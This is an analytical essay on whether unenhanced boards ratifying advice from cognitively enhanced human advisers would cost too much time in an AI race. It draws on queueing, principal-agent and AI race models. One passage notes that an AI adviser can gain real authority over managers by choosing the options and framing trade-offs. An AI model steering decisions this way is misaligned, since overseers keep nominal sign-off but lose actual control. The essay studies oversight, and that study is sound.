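# Does approval by unenhanced people slow enhanced advisers too much in an AI race?

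## Why enhanced advisers would need approval, and when time matters

Human intelligence amplification means using genetics, drugs, surgery or machines to make people much better at solving hard problems than they would otherwise have been. Some researchers who worry about advanced AI want it in order to solve AI alignment, the problem of building AI systems that reliably pursue what people want, which they think is too hard for today's researchers. People with stronger minds might solve it before a company or a state builds superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human.

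Cognitively enhanced people might also want different things from everyone else, or make mistakes nobody else can catch. One remedy would be to let them recommend and let others decide. An *enhanced adviser* is a person whose cognitive ability has been raised well above the normal range and who may recommend but not decide. A *lay ratifier* is an unenhanced person or body whose approval a recommendation needs before it takes effect. A lay ratifier can still be an expert, such as a professor of computer science.

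Approval takes time, and time may be short during the *AI transition*, the period in which AI systems go from assisting with human work to exceeding human ability in most of it. How much this delay matters depends a good deal on when enhanced advisers could exist.

### What enhancement would involve

Much of the recent technical case comes from Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, who publishes online as TsviBT. He spent about a decade on alignment research, much of it at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), and then co-founded the Berkeley Genomics Project, a nonprofit that Undark's *The Push for Artificial Inheritance* describes as promoting human genetic engineering. By "strong" amplification he means a gain of something like 30 or 50 IQ points, enough to take an average person to genius or a genius to world class. He uses IQ because researchers can measure it, and he grants that it misses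 much of what matters, such as wisdom and judgement. His survey of the field, *Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods*, sets a higher target: many people seven standard deviations above the mean, a level that chance alone would produce about once in a trillion births. It covers these main routes:

- Brain emulation: scientists scan a human brain, simulate it on a computer and then improve the simulation.
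- Adult gene editing: doctors edit gene variants that go with higher IQ into an adult's brain cells, for a gain of perhaps two or three standard deviations at best.
- Germline engineering, or reprogenetics: parents have a child from a cell whose genome carries many such variants.
- Signalling molecules: a drug returns adult brain tissue to something like the state in which children learn.
- Brain interfaces: electrodes link distant parts of one brain, or two people's brains. Present implants make fewer than 10,000 connections, and a large effect would probably take more than a million.
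- Neural transplantation: surgeons add upwards of 100 million laboratory-grown neurons.

Benson-Tilsen favours reprogenetics and estimates its effect on IQ using polygenic scores, which add up the small statistical effects of thousands of gene variants. Existing scores explain a little over 12 per cent of the variation in IQ, so the correlation between score and IQ is the square root of that share, or roughly one third. Selection that raised the score by 10 standard deviations would then raise IQ by about 3.3 standard deviations, or 50 points.

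That calculation extrapolates a correlation far beyond the range in which anyone has observed it. Some of the correlation is also not biological. Live Science's *New tech allows parents to 'score' IVF embryos for desirable traits* explains that genetically similar people tend to share regions and social circumstances, and that the scores reflect this. Choosing an embryo for its score would not give the child those circumstances. The main bottleneck, according to Benson-Tilsen, is that nobody fully knows how to put an engineered cell into the chemical state from which a healthy child develops.

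Products on sale today fall far short of 50 points. Nucleus Genomics, an embryo-testing company, projects a 14.3-point difference in IQ among ten embryos, according to Radar Digital's *Nucleus Genomics offers embryo selection by estimated IQ*. The gain over an embryo picked at random would be smaller than that spread, and critics dispute the estimate. Embryo editing is less developed. Stein (2026), in *This startup wants to prove gene-editing embryos is safe*, reports on a company that is still trying to show that it can repair disease genes without doing more harm than good.

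The children then have to grow up before they can do research. *The Biosingularity Alignment Problem Seems Harder than AI Alignment* (2025), a sceptical essay, estimates 15 to 30 years for the technology to reach large-scale use and at least 20 more before the children contribute to science. With some time for the work itself, its total is 40 to 50 years. Benson-Tilsen, an advocate, estimates in *New cause area* (2026) that the children would begin serious research 15 to 20 years after birth, and he presents better funding as a way to reach that stage in 40 years rather than 50. Both timelines therefore end around the 2060s or 2070s.

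Emulation might come sooner. One reader of Benson-Tilsen's *Overview* cited a prediction market that gave it a 48 per cent chance of arriving by 2039, but another comment there called such markets weak evidence for anything more than a year away.

### Why they would only advise

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI, the plan's best-known advocates, do not think that modestly enhanced people pose a major "human alignment" problem. *Why would making humans smarter help?*, on the website of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that such people would keep ordinary human brain architecture and emotions. They would also need to go only one or two steps beyond Einstein, far enough to work out how to build an aligned superintelligence without becoming superintelligent themselves. Yudkowsky and Soares set the conditions that the people start out visibly altruistic, the enhancement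 goes slowly, and the work happens inside a well-designed institution with good incentives. Even so, they call it entirely reasonable to worry about a power grab.

The condition about altruism suits some enhancement methods better than others, because adult volunteers have a record of conduct that others can examine and embryos don't. With reprogenetics, the choice comes twenty years later, when people decide which of the already enhanced adults to appoint, and those passed over can work for someone else.

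*The Biosingularity Alignment Problem* argues the opposite. People are known to scheme, betray and stage coups, and power tends to corrupt those who get it. Developers can currently read much of an AI model's written reasoning, restore an earlier version of the model, and run thousands of copies through tests, but they can't do any of this with a person. People also differ from one another, so finding one trustworthy genius is little evidence that others can be trusted.

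Part of this disagreement is about how many people would be enhanced. The essay describes as many as ten million new people a year, some with IQs in the 300s, with everyone else gradually ceding the economy to them. Yudkowsky and Soares have in mind a small research team. At that scale, there is less reason to fear that society will depend on its enhanced members, but the point about unreadable motives applies equally to a team of twenty. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who writes on AI risk, claims only that enhanced human workers inherit human motives by default. This is somewhat reassuring, but human motives include ambition.

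With an advisory arrangement, nobody has to settle this dispute in advance. Advisers with bad motives could still propose bad things, but they could not carry them out alone. Their recommendations would need *ratification*, meaning that other people approve, amend or reject them with binding effect. These ratifiers would be checking a written proposal rather than a mind they cannot read. This protects only to the extent that the ratifiers have *real authority*, which is effective control over a decision as opposed to the formal right to make it. A board that lacks the time, information or willingness to refuse gives only *nominal ratification*, in which it signs but could not have changed the outcome. Advisers who know far more than the board may gain real authority without anybody intending it, a problem economists have modelled for ordinary experts.

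Mild versions of the arrangement are familiar. Benson-Tilsen himself is a recommender in a 2026 grant round on human enhancement from the philanthropic Survival and Flourishing Fund. He and others evaluate the applications and propose sums, but he writes in *SFF's HSEE grant round* (2026) that he has no final granting power.

### One recommendation, from submission to decision

Suppose an AI project employs a dozen enhanced advisers and answers to a board of nine unenhanced people. The advisers conclude that a finished model is unsafe and recommend a pause before release. They submit a written case with the evidence, the alternatives they rejected and an estimate of what would be lost by waiting. The board's staff check that the file is complete, and outside experts repeat whatever parts of the analysis they can. The board then questions the advisers, perhaps asks a separate group of advisers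 to argue the other side, and approves, amends or rejects the recommendation. The time between submission and decision is the recommendation's *latency*, which in this example is six weeks.

Strategic choices, such as whether to pause, publish or deploy, come up only a few times a year, so they rarely have to queue for approval, and the main drawback is the time each review takes. The harm done by a six-week review depends on what happens during it. If the model stays in the laboratory until the board rules, the review delays only the benefits of release. But if release goes ahead unless the board objects, the danger remains while the board deliberates. A recommendation to deploy a new safety method is different, because the project stands still while it waits for approval and its rivals keep working.

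Suppose the advisers now recommend moving half the project's computers from one line of alignment research to another. The steps are the same, but research decisions come up constantly, so the limit here is *throughput*, the number of recommendations the board can properly decide in a given period. If 20 come in each week and the board can handle 5, the backlog grows by 15 a week. After ten weeks, 150 are waiting and a new one will wait 30 weeks, even though the board spends no longer on each than before.

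Some of that waiting may be harmless. A delay holds up the whole project only if it falls on the *critical path*, the chain of steps that determines when the project finishes. A month in the queue can pass without delaying the project if the computers have other approved work to do, but the project loses the whole month if the next experiment can't begin until the board rules. Carlsmith's *Can we safely automate alignment research?* describes one way to avoid this when AI systems carry out the research, which is to let the work continue while people evaluate the results as they arrive and step in only when they find a problem. That could suit the allocation of computers, which the board can reverse the next week, but it suits publication badly because nobody can make a dangerous method secret again once it is published.

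A board under this kind of strain has two easy options. It can sign without reading, which is nominal ratification. Or it can adopt an *emergency exception*, a rule that allows action without the usual approval when delay seems too dangerous. The exception may include a *sunset clause*, which ends the power on a set date unless someone renews it.

### A halt, a race, and a halt that leaks

Yudkowsky and Soares do not offer enhancement as a way to win a race. They write that making people smarter than Einstein "is not a plan for how not to die in 2028 or ...". They expect that even many enhanced researchers would need years or decades to solve the alignment problem, and would probably fail under the pressure of an arms race. They therefore think the AI companies have to stop first. Carlsmith describes MIRI's strategy in the same order, with a global pause first and enhanced human labour second.

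If the halt holds, waiting for approval does little harm. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, would keep its restrictions in place until AI development is no longer catastrophically dangerous, with no fixed end date. One six-week wait would add about half a per cent to a twenty-year research programme. Fifty such waits in a row on the critical path would add almost six years, which is a long delay, but nobody would overtake the project in the meantime.

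In an open race, the delay from approval may not matter, because enhanced advisers would not exist yet. AI developers release new systems every few months, while reprogenetics takes a generation. Benson-Tilsen, however, thinks it is a mistake to be very confident (for example, 80 per cent or more) that human-level AI will arrive within 15 years. A slow enough race would give enhanced people time to join it.

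Enhanced advisers could also join a race through brain emulation, which Carlsmith lists as a possible fast route to enhanced labour if AI systems help to develop it. Emulated advisers could run at many times human speed and in many copies, so a board of ordinary people would fall further behind them than behind any biological genius. Benson-Tilsen also sees a greater risk of distorted or alien values from emulation than from any other method. The advisers most likely to appear during a race would therefore be the ones who most need a check, and the board would be slowest relative to them.

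Approval delays matter most when a halt in AI development is temporary or some developers evade it. Enhanced advisers may then have time to emerge while someone else is still advancing AI. Under Plan A, a proposal from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, the United States and China would reach an agreement in 2029, pause frontier development in 2035 and restart it in 2040. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) models such agreements and finds that each country keeps an incentive to advance in secret. Ten consecutive six-week waits for approval would use up nearly a quarter of a five-year pause.

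Plan A's dates are too early for reprogenetics, though, because a child born in 2027 would be 13 at the restart. Approval delays would be the main constraint only if the halt lasted for decades and some AI development continued despite it, or if an enhancement method that works on adults arrived early.

With a leak, nobody knows how much time is left. The draft treaty lists two threats, countries outside the agreement and covert state-backed projects inside it. It warns that leaders may come to weigh the risk of a hidden project against tearing up the agreement and building superintelligence themselves. Research can make a leak worse. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) cites decentralised training methods, which would make the agreement's own monitoring less reliable. A project's *lead* is the time a rival would need to reach its present position. If a board knew it had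 a two-year lead, it could plan its six-week reviews around it. When the competitor is secret, the board doesn't know its lead, and some of its own staff will say the lead is already gone.

### Who would skip the approval step

Some rivals could act without approval from unenhanced people. AI developers that employ no enhanced advisers have no such advice to approve, so they decide faster. But if enhanced advisers improve decisions, as the plan assumes, these developers also decide worse, and good advice that arrives six weeks late may still lead to better results. Defectors, who break a halt or never joined it, also avoid the approval step, but they have to hide their computers and staff.

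A project that waits for approval from unenhanced people could face a competitor whose enhanced staff think just as well but decide for themselves, without the wait. If Benson-Tilsen is right about access, no single project will have a monopoly on enhanced minds, and such competitors are likely. He considers it largely infeasible, and ethically fraught, to reserve enhancement for people whom someone has judged to be good. He also thinks society has a strong claim to equal access, because reprogenetics serves many purposes and parents already buy embryo screening to lower their children's risk of disease. In *HIA and X-risk part 1* he warns that a minority with sole access could use the technology to get round regulation, or could drift away from common morality, whereas wide access strengthens the majority that does the regulating.

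The first customers give a small hint of who will get early access to enhancement. City News Service's *Super babies?* describes the parents who buy embryo sequencing and scoring, at $50,000 to $200,000 a cycle, as mostly Silicon Valley executives, venture capitalists and entrepreneurs. D'Agostino (2026), in *Optimized Offspring*, observes that some families are buying a possible genetic advantage that others cannot afford. It would be a stretch to predict from this where enhanced adults will work in the 2060s, but so far access depends on ability to pay, and nobody is screening for altruism.

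### Evidence from neighbouring cases

Nobody has set up an arrangement of this kind, and the advisers do not exist, so the evidence has to come from cases that resemble one part of it. Formal models can show under what conditions delay or habitual deference does more harm than good, but not whether those conditions hold. Experiments in which people judge advice under time pressure approximate the position of lay ratifiers, but the laboratory adviser is seldom far more able than the subject. Regulators, ethics committees and firms have records of real waits, backlogs and refusals, but their applicants are ordinary experts. AI developers already face the competitive pressure, and they waive, shorten and sometimes keep their own safety reviews while rivals are close behind, but both the reviewers and the people they review are unenhanced. The legal history of emergencies offers evidence about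 what happens after an exception, when a government has acted without the usual approval and must choose whether to give the power back.

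## Models of the approval step: delay and deference

An approval step can fail a project by delaying good recommendations or by approving everything, which protects nobody. Economists, computer scientists and mathematicians have modelled both failures, though not with enhanced advisers in mind.

### A fixed wait inside a shorter cycle

Suppose a project works in cycles. The advisers spend 10 days on an experiment and a recommendation, and the board then takes 2 days to approve it before the next cycle can start. Each cycle lasts 12 days instead of the 10 it would take without a board, so approval reduces the number of cycles the project can complete in a year by 2/12, or 17 per cent. If better advisers or faster tools cut the work to 1 day while the board still takes 2, each cycle lasts 3 days instead of 1, and approval reduces the yearly number of cycles by 67 per cent.

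This is an instance of Amdahl's law, which the computer scientist Gene Amdahl proposed in 1967 to show how little a program gains from extra processors when they can share only part of the work. If a share p of the work speeds up N times and the rest does not speed up at all, the whole job speeds up by a factor of

1 / ((1 − p) + p/N).

In the example p is 10/12 and N is 10, so the project becomes four times as fast, not ten times. Even infinitely fast advisers would make it only six times as fast, because 2 of the original 12 days would remain. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) applies the same formula to people who work with AI agents. In that case, the fixed share is the novel part of a task, which still needs human thought.

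The 67 per cent loss is relative to a rival that has equally fast staff and skips approval. A rival with ordinary staff and no board needs 10 days per cycle, and the project with enhanced advisers and a board completes more than three cycles in that time.

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) derives a similar ceiling for AI research in which some tasks require people. Even with unlimited computing power, research capacity cannot exceed L/(1 − s)^(1/(1 − σ)), where L is the human workforce, s is the share of tasks AI can do, and σ measures how easily more of one task makes up for less of another. If AI can do nine tenths of the tasks and σ is 0.5, the ceiling is 100 times what the people could do alone. As σ falls towards zero, the ceiling drops to 10 times, the limit given by Amdahl's law. For approval, σ is close to zero, because no amount of extra analysis by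 the advisers can replace the board's signature.

Some work at AI developers is already speeding up faster than review. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, largely because its Claude models write the code. Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. It also expects human review to become the bottleneck in AI development if people cannot review code as fast as Claude produces it.

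One reply draws on Gustafson's law, a 1988 counterpoint to Amdahl's, which holds that people can use extra computing power to do a bigger job in the same time. Advisers who could finish an experiment in 1 day might instead spend 10 days on ten experiments and submit them together, which brings the loss back to 17 per cent. This works only if the board can judge ten results in 2 days and the advisers don't need the first result to choose the second experiment. *The Novelty Bottleneck* therefore limits this kind of gain to routine problems.

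### Working during the wait

The arithmetic so far assumes that all work stops while the board deliberates. In *Between Spark and Silicon*, an essay on AI tools in chip design, Wang (2026) applies Amdahl's formula to the time before engineers accept a design change. Wang then cautions that real workflows are not serial and that elapsed time depends on the critical path, so waiting for approval adds no delay while the advisers have other approved work to do.

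The advisers can also keep working as though the board had approved their recommendation. Suppose the work takes 1 day, approval takes 2, and the board refuses one recommendation in ten. Each refusal wastes the 2 days of work built on that recommendation. Approval then adds an average of 0.2 days per decision instead of 2, and the loss falls from 67 per cent to 17 per cent. This requires that the board can keep several reviews open at once and that the advisers can undo whatever they did while waiting.

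How much work the advisers would have to undo is hard to predict. Wang points out that a one-line change to a chip can invalidate nearly all the earlier tests, while a long rewrite may leave them valid. A small amendment by the board could likewise delay the advisers by an hour or a month.

### Queues form before the board is full

Waits can grow long even when the board has capacity to spare, because recommendations arrive irregularly. In the simplest queueing model, cases arrive at random at an average rate λ, and a single reviewing body decides them one at a time at an average rate μ. The time each case needs also varies at random. As long as λ is below μ, the mean time from submission to decision is

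1 / (μ − λ).

A board that can decide 10 cases a week takes an average of 0.2 weeks, or one working day, to decide a case when 5 arrive each week. It takes 1 week when 9 arrive and 2 weeks when 9.5 arrive, so about 6 per cent more submissions double the delay. At all three rates, the average case needs half a day of the board's attention and spends the rest of the time waiting behind other cases. A board that answers within a day is therefore idle half the time, and people running a project in a hurry will be tempted to give it more work.

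Uneven cases make the wait longer. Bartolucci and Vivo (2026), in *Queue & AI*, model people who review AI output, and calculate the mean wait before a reviewer opens a case as

ρ/(1 − ρ) × (1 + v²)/2 × m,

where ρ is the share of time the reviewers are busy, m is the mean review time and v is the spread of review times relative to their mean. In the simple model above v is 1. Suppose instead that 9 cases arrive each week, of which nine in ten take a quarter of a day and the tenth takes 2.75 days. The mean is still half a day, but the wait rises from 0.9 weeks to about 1.5. A board that handles both computer allocations and decisions to pause would have a mix like this.

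Better drafts don't necessarily help either. In Bartolucci and Vivo's example, AI drafts cut the average human time per task from 1 hour to 0.85, but a few contain errors that escape review and later take a long time to repair. When one task arrives every two hours, their formula gives a mean wait of 0.71 hours with AI drafts and 0.55 hours without them. The drafts shorten the wait only when more than about 0.76 tasks arrive per hour, a rate that would keep people working without AI busy about three quarters of the time.

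Reviewers who want to keep the queue short can spend less time on each case. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) expresses the limit as V × L ≤ C, where V is the number of outputs that need review, L the hours each needs and C the hours the reviewers have. When V × L exceeds C, some outputs go unreviewed or all get less attention, and if the excess persists, oversight becomes nominal. The overloaded board described earlier, which receives 20 recommendations a week and has time for 5, could review them all each week only by giving each one a quarter of the time it needs.

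Bartolucci and Vivo find that a rational reviewer starts cutting back before the limit. Their reviewer reads a draft only if its estimated chance of error is above

θ / (κK).

Here θ is the loss to the rest of the queue from an hour of the reviewer's time, κ is how quickly reading uncovers errors, and K is the loss from an error that gets through. In one example, risky drafts become more common, reviews take longer and θ rises, so the threshold rises from 11 per cent to 33 per cent. Even a reviewer who is neither lazy nor biased then passes drafts unread that have almost a one in three chance of being wrong, at a time when more drafts are wrong.

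A very large K would push the threshold back towards zero, which should reassure a board whose mistakes could be catastrophic. But θ depends on the losses from waiting, and in a race some people will argue that waiting is catastrophic too.

### What a second approval buys

Despite these delays, a second opinion offers protection. *The Architecture of Economic Systems* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1984) compares two ways of combining fallible judges, called hierarchy and polyarchy. In a hierarchy, two judges must approve a project in turn, while in a polyarchy approval from either is enough, so a project that one rejects can still go to the other. If each judge passes a given project with probability p, a hierarchy accepts it with probability p² and a polyarchy with probability p(2 − p).

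Suppose each judge passes 80 per cent of good projects and 30 per cent of bad ones:

| Arrangement | Good projects accepted | Bad projects accepted |
|---|---|---|
| One judge | 80% | 30% |
| Hierarchy of two | 64% | 9% |
| Polyarchy of two | 96% | 51% |

Advisers who answer to a board form a hierarchy. With these figures, the board cuts the share of bad recommendations that take effect from 30 per cent to 9 per cent, but it also blocks 16 per cent of the good ones. If good and bad recommendations are equally common, the board's approval is worthwhile whenever a bad decision loses more than about three quarters of what a good one gains. If nine recommendations in ten are good, as one might hope from enhanced advisers, it is worthwhile only when a bad decision loses more than about seven times what a good one gains. Releasing an unsafe model would easily meet that condition, but allocating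 computers poorly would rarely do so.

Sah and Stiglitz found the conditions that favour polyarchy more plausible for whole economies, partly because firms that expect mostly bad ideas will screen strictly. An AI race is also a polyarchy, since one developer can build what another has declined to build. If a project with a board accepts 9 per cent of bad ideas and a rival without one accepts 30 per cent, the chance that at least one of them goes ahead with a given bad idea is 36 per cent, compared with 51 per cent if neither had a board.

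These figures all depend on the board judging independently. If it approves everything it receives, the project again accepts 30 per cent of bad ideas and still loses the 2 days.

### When a ratifier stops looking

*Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) models a superior, the principal, who has the right to overrule a subordinate, the agent. Here the principal is the board and the agent is an adviser. They face several possible plans that look identical at first, and at least one plan is so bad for each party that neither would choose blindly. Each investigates and learns either everything about the plans or nothing.

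If the board learns the facts, it picks its own favourite plan. If it learns nothing, it accepts whatever the adviser suggests, because the suggestion is on average better than doing nothing. The board's expected payoff is

EB + (1 − E)eαB − g(E).

- B is the value to the board of its favourite plan.
- E is the probability that the board's investigation succeeds, and g(E) is the cost of that investigation.
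- e is the probability that the adviser's investigation succeeds.
- α is the share of B that the board can expect from the adviser's favourite plan. An α of 0.7 could mean that the two favourites coincide seven times in ten and that the adviser's is otherwise worthless to the board.

Success in its own investigation gives the board B, where reliance on the adviser would have given it eαB on average. The board therefore keeps investigating until the difference equals the cost of a little more effort, g′(E):

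(1 − eα)B = g′(E).

To see the effect of time pressure, let B be 100, e be 0.9 and α be 0.7, and let the investigation cost cE²/2, where a higher c means that the board has less time to investigate. The left side is then 37 and the right side is cE, so E is 37/c. The adviser has real control when it has learned something and the board has learned nothing, which happens with probability (1 − E)e. At c = 50, the board finds out for itself with probability 0.74, and the adviser controls 23 per cent of decisions. At c = 200, E falls to about 0.19 and the adviser controls 73 per cent of decisions, although the board's formal powers are the same.

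The quadratic cost and the fixed e are simplifications. In Aghion and Tirole's model, the adviser chooses how hard to work, and works harder when expecting less interference. That raises e, which gives the board even less reason to look. If e rose to 1 at c = 200, E would fall to 0.15 and the adviser would control 85 per cent of decisions.

The adviser can also gain control without time pressure, because the board investigates less when the adviser is more capable and more trusted. If e is 1 and α is 0.9, the left side of the condition falls to 10. Even with the lower cost, c = 50, the board then investigates successfully only a fifth of the time, and the adviser controls the other 80 per cent of decisions.

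### Overload and urgency

Aghion and Tirole model overload by giving the principal several agents to supervise, with a cost that depends on the total attention they take. With the quadratic cost, giving a board four advisers to check instead of one has the same effect as raising c from 50 to 200. With twelve advisers, E falls to 0.06 and the advisers control 84 per cent of decisions.

Aghion and Tirole also find that a profit-seeking firm does best with a somewhat overloaded principal, because agents show more initiative when they expect less interference. A firm that applied this result to its safety board would deliberately understaff it. Orzach and Quist (2024), in *Managerial Intervention, Employee Motivation, and Collaboration*, show that interference can also encourage effort. In their model, the principal investigates after the agent proposes an idea and reveals what it is worth to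 each of them. If their interests are close, the principal mostly stops ideas that the agent would have regretted too, so the agent's effort is more likely to produce a good result. Their example is Steve Jobs, who once went through 50 designs for a cardboard box and whose designers often described his interventions as motivating. If the interests conflict, closer checking discourages the agent, as in Aghion and Tirole's model.

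On a large board, each member may also leave the work to the others. Suppose nine members split the benefit of a good decision equally, but each bears the full burden of their own investigation, with c = 50. In Aghion and Tirole's version for several principals, the chance that any of them finds out is 39 per cent, compared with 74 per cent for one person who keeps the whole benefit. If every member has the full benefit at stake, as when survival depends on the decision, the same calculation gives 81 per cent.

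Aghion and Tirole model urgency with a different set-up. The adviser makes a proposal, the board investigates it, and the only loss is the benefit forgone during the investigation. The proposal becomes obsolete at a fixed date, and the board chooses how long to investigate before signing anyway. It investigates for less time when that date is near and when α is high, and it signs at once if α is high enough.

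For example, suppose the board needs two weeks on average to find out, with the same chance of success each week, and does not discount the future. (Aghion and Tirole assume that the chance declines.) With α at 0.7, the board stops looking once the proposal has about 4.7 weeks of usefulness left. It would therefore investigate a proposal with a six-week life for at most 1.3 weeks and approve one with a four-week life immediately. With α at 0.9, it would investigate even a proposal with a 20-week life for at most 2 weeks. In a race, a rival's progress can make a decision obsolete, so a shrinking lead has the same effect as a shorter life. Raising c in the earlier example therefore moves the result in the right direction, though the mechanism differs. Experiments on hurried reviewers test whether real people behave this way.

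The order of work also matters. In the main version of the model, the board and the adviser investigate simultaneously. If the board instead waits for the proposal before investigating, e drops out of the board's calculation and the condition becomes (1 − α)B = g′(E). In the example, E is then 0.60 at c = 50 and 0.15 at c = 200. Trust still reduces checking, but greater ability does so only if it leads the board to expect more from the proposals, which raises α, or makes them harder to follow, which raises c.

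A board that waits for the proposal saves effort, because it can build on the adviser's report, but it may run out of time. Aghion and Tirole note that company directors and outside thesis examiners who wait for the documents usually have to approve them. They add that an adviser with divergent interests might submit late to leave less time for scrutiny. A board that suspected this could treat a late submission as a warning, but they do not model this interaction.

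### Advice that nobody can check

In Aghion and Tirole's model, information is "hard" if the other party can verify it instantly and at no cost, and "soft" if the other party can't verify it at all. A proof that a computer can check is close to hard information. A researcher's sense that a promising line of work will fail is soft, so a board can only accept or reject it without checking it.

Much of the advice that people would want from enhanced researchers is probably a matter of judgement. Anthropic says that humans still have an advantage over its models in research taste and judgement, including choosing problems and recognising dead ends. Better judgement of this kind is a large part of what human enhancement would be for, but an adviser may be unable to support it with reasons that a board can test.

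The board's formal powers are more useful when information can be verified. Aghion and Tirole describe a case in which one of the plans would harm the principal. An uninformed principal can refuse to sign until the agent produces evidence that rules that plan out. A board could make the same threat without knowing which plan is best.

The adviser also has to be willing to explain. Let β be the share of the adviser's own benefit that would remain if the board chose its favourite plan. In Aghion and Tirole's model, a subordinate gains from helping the principal to understand only if β is greater than e, so the adviser has less reason to explain as e rises. An adviser with an e of 0.9 would want an informed board only if the board's choice preserved more than 90 per cent of the benefit the adviser hoped to get.

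Even a willing adviser decides what the board gets to see. *Behavioural feasible set* (2026), which applies this economic theory to AI advice, warns that a system can acquire real authority by choosing the options and framing the trade-offs, while managers keep the formal sign-off. An enhanced adviser could do this with hard information by presenting only those true facts that favour one plan. *Designing Human-AI Collaborative Science* (2026) sets a stricter standard for human approval, under which the approver must be able to inspect the evidence and objections, ask for further checks and actually overrule the recommendation. Soft advice fails the first requirement because it gives the board no evidence to inspect.

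### Whether deference is a mistake

A defender of the advisers could reply that deference is rational when values agree. If α and e are both 1, the board gains nothing by investigating and should sign. Wouter Dessein showed in 2002 that handing over the decision altogether is likewise efficient only when the two sides' preferences are close enough. Even with α at 0.7, the rise in c from 50 to 200 lowers the board's expected payoff only from 77 to 66, while the adviser's share of decisions triples.

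This reply assumes the point at issue, because Aghion and Tirole treat α as a fixed number above zero that the principal knows. That may be reasonable for a division manager with a pet project, but enhanced advisers are made to seek approval because nobody knows their α, and it could be far below zero. In a footnote, they suggest that the principal has reason to keep the formal right to decide because an agent with full authority might sometimes impose very bad decisions. Yet that right gives little protection to a principal who signs every proposal without checking it.

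An average α can also hide a dangerous adviser. An α of 0.7 could describe a group in which 99 advisers in 100 have an α of 0.8 and one has an α of −9.2. The board's best E is the same as before, because only the average enters the formula, but that one adviser's favourite plan would leave the board 920 worse off, more than nine times what the board's own best plan would gain. The board couldn't identify that adviser from a record of good advice, because the adviser could behave well until a decision was important enough to be worth betraying the board over.

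The board could instead refuse everything it had not understood for itself. At c = 200 it would then investigate until E reached 0.5, and its expected payoff would be 25. If α really is 0.7, the board would otherwise expect 66, so this caution reduces its expected payoff by more than 60 per cent. The loss would be smaller where information is hard, because the adviser could then help the board to understand.

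Aghion and Tirole also analyse a compromise in which the agent acts at once and the principal can reverse the action later at some loss. The principal does so only when the gain exceeds the loss, and therefore keeps a check on important matters but not on small ones. Letting the advisers work while they wait for approval is similar, and both arrangements suit only actions that the board can undo.

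## Models of what lost time costs against rivals

When a board cannot reverse a decision afterwards, the project has to wait for approval before acting, while a rival that skips approval keeps working. Suppose a project leads by six months and makes 40 such decisions a year on its critical path, waiting three days for each. The waits total 120 days a year, so its lead shrinks by about four months a year and the rival catches up after 18 months. If the board reviews only ten of the decisions, the project loses about one month a year and stays ahead for six years.

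This sum assumes that both projects work equally fast, that neither learns from the other, and that the board never catches an error.

A project that stands still for four months a year keeps its lead if it works 50 per cent faster than its rival the rest of the time. If faster work also brings decisions to the board sooner, the project has to work almost twice as fast, because every extra decision adds another wait. With ten reviews a year, a speed advantage of about 10 per cent is enough in either case. Enhanced advisers could very probably provide 10 per cent, but doubling a project's speed would be hard for a dozen people.

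Imitation helps the leader to keep some of its lead. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, a follower advances partly through its own research and partly by copying what the leader has already worked out. As it closes in, it has less left to copy. If the leader halts, the follower catches up after

ln(1 + u) / δ months,

where δ is the share of the gap that copying closes each month and u is the ratio of copying to own research when the halt begins. A follower that is six months behind and gets about four fifths of its progress from copying needs 12 months to catch up. If the leader only slows down by a third, as in the 40-decision example, the same equations shrink its lead from six months of full-speed work to about three and a half, where it stays. A rival that does its own research gives the leader much less room. With the leader's computing power, a follower six months behind catches up in 4.4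 months.

### Safety as the price of speed

A board that catches errors may justify the delay it causes, and race models represent that benefit as a lower risk of catastrophe. Much of this work goes back to *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman. Each team has a capability c and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest c − s builds the AI first and avoids disaster with probability s. A safe win is worth 1 to the winner and 1 − e to each loser, where e measures the enmity between teams. A disaster is worth 0 to every team.

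Suppose the leader, with safety level s, is ahead by Δ and both sides know it. The second team can overtake by cutting its own safety to just below s − Δ, which gives it an expected payoff of about s − Δ. If it stays behind, it expects s(1 − e). It therefore overtakes whenever s is greater than Δ/e, so the leader has to keep its safety level at or below Δ/e to stay ahead. With e at 1, a lead of 0.3 allows a safety level of 0.3, and a lead of 0.2 allows only 0.2. A project that loses part of its lead while it waits for approval will then be under pressure to take more risk.

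More teams make this worse because the top two are likely to be closer together. If capabilities are spread evenly at random between 0 and 1, the gap between first and second is on average a third with two teams and a sixth with five. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman also found that teams take more risks when they know each other's capabilities. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, call this an information hazard and expect a pause to be easier to sustain when it is uncertain who is ahead.

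### The value of a month

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, asks how much faster competing AI labs go than they would under a common rule. The model covers a "takeoff period" that begins when AI can automate machine learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Each of three labs chooses what share of its computing power to use to make AI more capable. Another 5 per cent goes to safety research, and the rest serves customers.

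Gan measures danger by cumulative hazard, H, which adds up each month's risk. The probability of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−H), so an H of 1.39 means 75 per cent. Slower work leaves more time for safety research, but it also keeps dangerous systems in use for longer. The *value of a month* is the net reduction in H from one more month of delay, so a value of 1 per cent means that H falls by 0.01.

A lab's *hurdle* is the value at which it will accept the extra month. With N labs, the racing hurdle is

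Nr + κ(N − 1)π,

where r is the monthly discount rate, κ is how much an early arrival improves a lab's odds of winning the commercial prize, and π is the prize's share of what the industry stands to gain. A lab that speeds up gets the whole benefit of earlier income but bears only one Nth of the hazard it adds, which is why r appears N times. With r at 0.25 per cent, discounting and this hazard externality come to 0.75 per cent a month for three labs. The contest for the prize adds 7.5 per cent, for a total of about 8.3. A common rule moves all the labs together, so nobody gains on anyone else and the hurdle is just r.

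| Arrangement | Hurdle per month | Computing power spent on capability | Takeoff period | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three labs racing | 8.3% | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| No prize for speed | 0.75% | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
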